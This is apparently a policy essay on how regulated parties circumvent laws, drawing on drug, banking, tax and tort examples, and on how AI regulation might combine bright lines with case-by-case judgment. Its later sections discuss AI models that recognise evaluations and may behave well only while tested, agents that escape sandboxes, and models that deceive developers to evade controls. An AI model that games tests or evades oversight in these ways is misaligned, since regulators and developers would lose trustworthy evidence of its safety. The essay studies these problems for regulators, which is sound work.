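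Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, bans the supply, for human consumption, of anything that can produce a psychoactive effect, whatever its chemical structure. Some substances, such as alcohol and medicines, are exempt. Prosecutors have to prove the effect but not any harm. Defendants in laughing-gas cases argued that the gas was an exempt medicine or was not psychoactive, and the courts rejected both arguments.

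The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that 332 shops had stopped selling the new drugs and that far fewer adults were using them. The law took effect nationwide at once, so the reviewers had no comparison group, but overall drug use had not fallen, so the Act is a likely cause of the drop in use of the new drugs. However, street dealers replaced shops as the main source, use in prisons continued or rose, and new drugs kept appearing. The Act seems to have worked on sellers who wanted to stay within the law but not on those who did not care, and most AI companies are more like the first group.

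### Deposits just under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. They add together a customer's transactions from the same day, but a customer could avoid a report by depositing $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday. Congress therefore made it an offence, called *structuring*, to arrange transactions in order to evade the reports.

Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay a gambling debt. When the casino told him about the reporting rule, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid a report. Congress then removed the word "willfully" from the offence. Even when the money is legal, the government can now convict a person by proving that they split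 up the transactions, knew that banks must report large ones, and meant to prevent a report.

That last feature caused problems in enforcement. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of structuring seizures made by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, from 2012 to 2014. Auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of these (91%), they found no evidence of an illegal source or any other illegal activity. The IRS had established tax violations in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

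Agents usually seized the money based on the pattern of deposits and asked the reasons for it afterwards. An honest shop might deposit $9,500 at a time because its insurance covers only $10,000 in cash. In 54 investigations the owners gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that agents had considered it.

The audit is better evidence of how a purpose test can fail in practice than of the honesty of all 252 owners, since agents who settle a case quickly may never look for an underlying crime. The government needed only probable cause to seize the money, and only one owner fought the case to a judgment. She won because the government had filed its claim late. For everyone else, a suspicious pattern was in effect enough, so the anti-evasion law worked like a second bright line. In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring except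 in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such seizures had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015.

### Tax shelters

Tax law makes thousands of distinctions, such as the one between debt and shares. A company can usually deduct the interest it pays to lenders but not the dividends it pays to shareholders, so banks design investments that legally count as debt but behave much like shares. The sociologist Doreen McBarnet calls this *creative compliance*, obeying the letter of a law to defeat its purpose. A legislature can ban each scheme as it appears, but every new clause creates new distinctions that companies can exploit.

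Many countries have therefore adopted a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets officials cancel the tax benefit of a deal that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. American judges developed a similar doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Under it, a deal must change the taxpayer's economic position in some meaningful way apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. Suppose a company pays $1 million in fees for a circle of loans whose only other effect is to save it $20 million in tax. Each loan may be legal, but the deal as a whole fails both tests.

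David Weisbach, a tax scholar, has argued that such rules let the rest of the tax code stay simple. Drafters don't need a clause for every improbable scheme, and most taxpayers never encounter the vaguer standard because their affairs are ordinary. Critics usually object that an honest company cannot be sure which deals an official will call abusive. Britain's version, from 2013, reduces that uncertainty by covering only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Officials must also consult an independent panel before they use it.

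Some evidence suggests that these rules work, but it is not conclusive. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, studied 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after China's rule took effect in January 2008. But China cut its main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25% on the day the rule took effect, which also reduced the gain from avoiding tax.

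The tax rule and the structuring offence are both *anti-circumvention clauses*, which forbid arrangements made to get around a rule. Like the drug laws based on effect, they require someone to answer questions that a bright line is supposed to avoid, such as what a drug does or why a customer split a deposit. Answering those questions is still easier than proving harm, because a prosecutor does not have to show that the drug hurt anybody or that the cash paid for a crime.

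### Escaping a harm test

A company can weaken a future case against it by not looking for danger. In the early 1980s, researchers at the tobacco company Philip Morris found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company closed their laboratory in 1984, and ten years later the researchers told Congress that Philip Morris had feared the results would hurt it in lawsuits. Negligence law can partly deal with this, because a court may decide that a careful company would have done the tests. If an offence requires intent or actual knowledge, a company that didn't know of the danger can be convicted only if the prosecutor proves that it stayed ignorant deliberately.

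A company can also move a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with little money. Suppose a manufacturer worth $10 billion uses a process with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million. If it hands the process to a subsidiary with $20 million in assets, the expected payout falls to at most $200,000. Courts can make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, but they seldom do if the two have kept their affairs properly separate.

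In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied this incentive in work that exposes people to slow-acting dangers. The long delay between exposure and disease gives a company time to separate the risky work from its assets. They found that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s were linked to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. That pattern fits deliberate evasion, but it does not show why any particular company was founded, and some may have been specialists. In records of American chemical spills, small firms seem to have caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills in states with strict liability, but the type of liability did not help explain spills of halogenated solvents.

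A large company can also gain from delay without moving anything. Hiller describes how the cause of asbestos injuries was hard to see because they appeared long after exposure, affected only some of the people exposed, and included diseases that can have other causes. The manufacturer Johns-Manville postponed liability and sometimes escaped it. Unlike a subsidiary with almost no assets, though, a large company can pay once it loses.

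Confidential settlements keep evidence from the next victim. General Motors secretly settled some claims over faulty ignition switches before it recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. A Florida law stops courts from concealing information about public hazards in this way.

Most remedies for these tactics are narrow bright-line rules. A law can require companies to run the tests, carry a minimum amount of insurance or disclose serious accidents, and punish a company that doesn't comply even if nobody was hurt.

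### Which tactics have reached AI

The clearest documented example of redesign in the AI industry is Nvidia's A800 chip. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched the computing performance of the restricted A100. Nvidia had cut its data speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, so it fell outside the rule and was legal to export. A year later the government rewrote the limits to cover the A800.

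In the table, "predicted" means that the tactic is reasonable to expect based on other industries, but AI companies are not known to have used it.

| Tactic | Law it weakens | Status in AI | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning a chip to fall outside an export limit | Bright line | Documented | New drugs |
| Splitting or relabelling a training run | Bright line | Predicted | Cash deposits |
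| Moving training to another country | Bright line | Predicted | Foreign drug laboratories |
| Replacing confidential data with a close substitute | Bright line | Predicted | New drugs |
| Not testing for dangerous abilities | Harm or intent test | Predicted | Philip Morris |
| Releasing a model through a thinly funded subsidiary | Harm test | Predicted | Hazardous industries |
| Settling claims in secret | Harm test | Predicted | General Motors |
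| A model recognising that it is in a test | Any law that relies on tests | Recognition documented; effect on behaviour uncertain | Volkswagen |

Suppose a law applies to models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more. A company could split a project of 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations equally between two subsidiaries, or describe the later stages as work on a separate product. Legislators could respond by adding together all the computing that related companies put into one model. The law would still have a clear threshold, but people would dispute when one model becomes another, just as bank customers exploited the difference between one day and the next.

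A purpose clause could cover what the counting rule missed by forbidding any arrangement made mainly to stay under the threshold. Regulators would have to enforce it carefully, because a company that stops at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations may, like the shop that deposits $9,500, have an innocent reason, such as saving money. But they would have better evidence than the IRS had. Large AI companies plan their training months ahead, and their budgets and emails would often show why they chose a particular size. These companies are also few enough that a regulator could hear each one's explanation before acting.

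Moving abroad is harder to prevent. Rannazzisi reported that most of the newer designer drugs came from foreign laboratories, which made the Analogue Act less of a deterrent. An AI developer could similarly train a model in a country without a ban and sell access to it over the internet. The EU's AI Act deals with this by covering companies that sell into the EU, wherever they are based. That gives officials power over a developer that wants European customers, but little over one that publishes its model for free and has no office or assets in Europe.

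The RealPage settlement allows rent software to base recommendations on public data, so a company would not have to hide anything to get around it. If software could use advertised rents to estimate competitors' actual rents to within 1%, it might recommend almost the same prices as it did before the settlement. Nobody has shown that this happens. A legislature could ban any substitute that works as well as confidential data, but a court would then need experts to compare the two, as it does with drugs under the Analogue Act. New York's broader ban on pooled data avoids the need for that comparison.

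### Tests that a product can recognise

Regulators used to measure car emissions mainly in laboratories, where every car followed the same driving pattern. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year before it admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

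The emissions limit was a clear number, and American law already banned devices that switch off pollution controls in normal driving. Neither rule helped while officials relied on a test that the car could detect. The EU later added compulsory road tests.

AI models create a similar problem, even if nobody planned it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not mean that the model behaved better as a result, and recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulation of its own break-ins. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, the developer of an AI model may not know which way the test result was changed.

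A law against deliberately building a model to deceive testers would cover an AI company that copied Volkswagen, but not a model that had learned to recognise tests during ordinary training, because nobody would have intended that.

A model that breaks into a computer during a test can break into computers, even if it detected the test. Passing is less reliable evidence, because a dangerous model that detects the test may behave well until it is over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly fails none of the others. Of the 92 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 2%. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave well, it catches only four. Now 96 models pass and six of them are dangerous, or about 6%. Passing still lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 6%, but a regulator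 who did not know that some models detected the test would put it at about 2%, a third of the true figure.

The burden of proof determines who suffers from this uncertainty. If a developer has to show that a model is safe before releasing it, officials who distrust the tests can refuse permission, and a temporary ban may last until somebody invents a better test. Under a law like Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to prove an imminent danger, so a reassuring but unreliable result would help the developer keep the model on sale. Negligence law falls in between, because a developer could once have argued that relying on a good result was reasonable care, but that argument weakens as evidence grows that models recognise tests.

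The closest equivalent of a road test is to monitor models in use and require developers to report what goes wrong. Like the road tests on Volkswagen's cars, this finds some problems only after the product is on sale, which may be too late for an open-weight model.

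## Laws that combine bans with case-by-case judgment

Montana now has a speed limit of 70 and a separate duty to slow down when the road is icy. Legislators could similarly combine fixed rules with case-by-case judgment in AI law in at least four ways: a presumption that the defendant can rebut, a ban with exceptions for licence holders, a broad duty with a safe harbour, and rules that an agency can update.

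### Presumptions that a defendant can rebut

Under a *rebuttable presumption*, a regulator proves one fairly simple fact, and the conduct is then illegal unless the defendant shows that its own case is harmless. American courts treat large mergers this way. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), two banks wanted to form one with at least 30% of the local market, and the Supreme Court presumed from its size that the merger was illegal. A merger case now has three steps:

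1. The government proves that the merged company would have a very large share of a concentrated market.
2. The companies offer evidence that competition would survive, for example because new competitors could easily enter.
3. If that evidence is good enough, the government has to produce more evidence of likely harm.

A legislature could similarly presume that any model able to break into computers is too dangerous to release, but let the developer prove that its safeguards work. Suppose 100 models can do this, and good safeguards make 60 of them safe. A flat ban stops all 100. Under the presumption, suppose the developers of 50 safe models prove their case, and the developers of 5 dangerous ones wrongly persuade the regulator. The law then stops 35 dangerous models and only 10 safe ones.

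If a defendant can rebut a legal presumption with modest evidence, the presumption merely postpones the full inquiry. In *United States v. Baker Hughes*, a 1990 merger case about drilling rigs, a federal appeals court held that the companies did not have to make a "clear" showing to rebut the presumption, and the government lost even though only a few firms sold the rigs. With AI, much of the evidence would be the developer's own test results, which may be unreliable if the model recognised that it was being tested.

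### Bans with a licence or an exemption

American law forbids the sale of a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company runs the trials and submits the results, and the FDA decides whether they show that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. The FDA can also withdraw its approval later.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something similar for AI. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that their bill would bar advanced AI systems from interstate and foreign commerce until they met safety criteria. The Department of Energy would run the tests, which could include deliberate attacks on the model and evaluations by outsiders.

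A licensing system depends on the people who examine the applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a safety check on models that the government buys, and observes that the check would be binding only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had the capacity to carry it out. If five developers each finished a new version every two months, and each evaluation took one team six weeks, CAISI would need four teams. With only two, it would have to delay about half the models or approve them unexamined.

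Exemptions can also undermine a ban. The law on food additives exempts ingredients generally recognised as safe, by which legislators meant things like salt and vinegar. But for decades companies have been able to decide for themselves that a new ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. An exemption for research could undermine an AI ban in the same way, since a developer can describe almost everything it does before release as research.

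### A broad duty with a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it follows a list of practices. Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a weaker version. If developers met its specific requirements, such as documenting a system's known risks, a court would presume they had taken the reasonable care the Act required. The state's attorney general could still try to prove otherwise.

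A safe harbour gives companies much of the certainty of a fixed rule without forbidding other ways of being careful, but companies may take only the precautions on its list. The owner of the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* might have won if it could have relied on a list written before radio. A safe harbour for AI testing would need frequent revision, and it should not protect a company that knows its model is dangerous despite good test results.

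### Rules that an agency can update

A legislature can also set the aim of a law and leave an agency to write the details. In the United States, the agency usually publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This could keep the threshold from becoming outdated as training becomes more efficient.

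But agencies can be as slow as legislatures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a major standard. US agencies' decisions also became easier to challenge in court in 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. A law that gave an agency vague powers over AI would therefore invite lawsuits.

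### How specific should a requirement be?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers policymakers a method for deciding how detailed each requirement should be. They answer one set of questions to find the most detail that makes sense and another to decide who should supply it. A requirement can range from a principle, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to a rule that prescribes an exact test. The detail can go in legislation, an agency's regulations, or voluntary standards from a technical body.

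| How specific should the requirement be at most? | Who should specify it? |
|---|---|
| How well do people understand the risk? | Who has the expertise and information? |
| Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it? | How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that? |
| How important is legal certainty? | Whose incentives match the law's aim? |
| Do the companies' incentives match the law's aim? | Can the higher body supervise the lower one? |

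The last question matters in the EU because authorities presume that a company obeys the law if it follows an official standard. If industry dominates the standards body, companies could therefore write their own safe harbour.

Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper of 2023. The table shows three of their results.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reasons | Who supplies the detail |
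|---|---|---|---|
| A policy that ties precautions to a model's abilities | Rather abstract | Experts disagree about which precautions are adequate | Developers, with regulators overseeing them |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know what to ask for, and companies may want to withhold it | Regulators |
| Protecting models from theft | In between | Some attacks on AI are poorly understood, but security experts know a lot about others | Regulators and standards bodies, drawing on national security experts |

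For most practices they recommend starting with principles, supervising developers closely, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. For example, a developer might submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. The law would set a vague standard, but the developer would have to show that its system met it.

The advice rests on seven stated assumptions. It still looks right that people understand the risks poorly and that safety practices are immature. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company thought it had sealed. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner commentary on independent testing, argues that nobody can yet say when a system has been tested enough to count as safe. The assumption that frontier developers can cope with uncertain regulation is more plausible than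 it was in 2024, because the companies have grown so much.

Two others are harder to apply: that companies' incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators are better at judging safety practices than at writing rules. Schuett and colleagues concede that misaligned incentives could favour either approach, since a company that cannot be trusted with a vague principle may also exploit the gaps in a precise rule. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations cited that summer's AI incidents when they urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards.

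Few governments have tried the close supervision that Schuett and colleagues recommend, so regulators' ability to judge companies' practices is largely untested. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus for a less demanding approach, in which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

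The advice to write rules later also depends on safety practices maturing before models become too dangerous, and the rapid automation of AI research in 2026 makes that less likely. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions fail. They give two examples, listing abilities that models are forbidden to have and capping the computing power used for training, and both resemble parts of the Sanders-Casar bill.

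### Three bills in Congress

According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in what has to happen before a model is released.

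| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard | Meeting safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who has to persuade whom | The developer has to persuade the regulator | The government has to justify blocking the model | The developer has to satisfy the standards; the Commerce Secretary can still block the model |
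| Likely result if the evidence is inconclusive | The model waits | The model goes on sale | It depends on how the standards treat doubt |

The MONITOR Act combines a ban with licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. The FRONTIER Act is closer to a harm-based standard, because it would set no federal safety limit for developers and officials would have to decide that a particular model was dangerous. Supporters of the original July version thought fixed limits would soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wanted verifiers to compete and be held accountable for real-world outcomes.

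Whether verifiers should be private is a separate question. An earlier draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have had CAISI license private verifiers and would have fined developers $1 million per violation. A technology industry group objected that the verifiers' audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A market for verification could attract money and talent to a field that lacks both. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also have the advantage of seeing models before the company used them internally.

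The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could require a specified level of human oversight too. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

This is a bright line that officials and companies would draw case by case. For example, a developer might have to promise that AI systems doing research would use no more than a set amount of computing each month. Its records would show whether it kept the promise, so nobody would have to prove harm. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be harder to enforce. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether progress had exceeded the limit.

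The SAFE AI Act's main problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, a power that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Most other measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. By then, if training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model might need only about a fifteenth as much computing to match one from March 2027. For its first 18 months, the Act would work mostly as a harm-based standard, probably without the embedded evaluators who could supply the evidence. Sending in the evaluators first would make sense, since they could start work before anyone had agreed on the standards.

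### Bright lines around paperwork

Congress has not passed any of these bills, but three states already have laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Carnegie Endowment (2025) partly attributes the states' shift from liability to transparency to the controversy over SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic had criticised for allowing enforcement before harm occurred.

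California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

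These laws are bright-line prohibitions on failing to publish or report. The state can prove a violation without showing that the model was dangerous. It only has to show, for example, that a large developer has not published a safety framework, or that a report in California arrived on the twentieth day, after the deadline.

The laws leave judgments about the danger itself mostly to the developer. Companies have a reason to promise less, because following a vague published plan satisfies the law, while missing a step in a strict one can violate it. Reporting also involves judgment, because someone has to decide whether an event counts as an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm, unlike the state laws. The draft might therefore have covered an escape that hurt nobody, but it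 left out models that use deception to evade their developers' controls.

Even so, disclosure laws give regulators and courts some of the evidence they need under any other law. A published framework also makes it easier for a claimant to show that a company ignored its own precautions. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

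### Capture, abuse and delay

All four combinations give someone discretion, and the companies have good reason to influence that person. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software involved. AI regulators would depend at least as much on the companies' knowledge. If developers could choose their own verifiers, the verifiers would also have a financial reason to be lenient.

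Officials can abuse discretion too. A president who disliked an AI company could delay its licence, or threaten to. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses limiting each company's progress according to how risky officials judge its work to be. This would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even ones that needed ten times as much computing power. But because such judgments are subjective, the proposal is more vulnerable than simpler limits to a malicious or incompetent government.

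Court review is the usual protection, but it can take months. A developer that has to win in court before releasing a model loses months of sales if the refusal was wrongful, while a dangerous model may stay in use that long if the government has to win before stopping it. A short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing, the remedy the DEBT Box case pointed to, limits both problems.

Expiry dates can also stop an exemption from making a ban ineffective. A developer with a one-year research exemption would have to explain its work before the exemption could be renewed. But renewal can become routine, as it did when Congress kept extending the temporary fentanyl ban and the suspension of the saccharin ban.

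Fixed deadlines push agencies to decide, but the rule for missed deadlines matters more. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead if officials have taken no action. A new drug, however, remains illegal to sell if the FDA misses its target date for reviewing it. The FDA's default is safer for a model that could do irreversible harm, although it would let an understaffed agency keep a model banned simply by failing to review it.

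Deadlines can also lead to careless decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA researchers disputed the analysis. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, so it should have enough staff to meet its deadlines and the right to one short extension when the developer has not handed over its test results.
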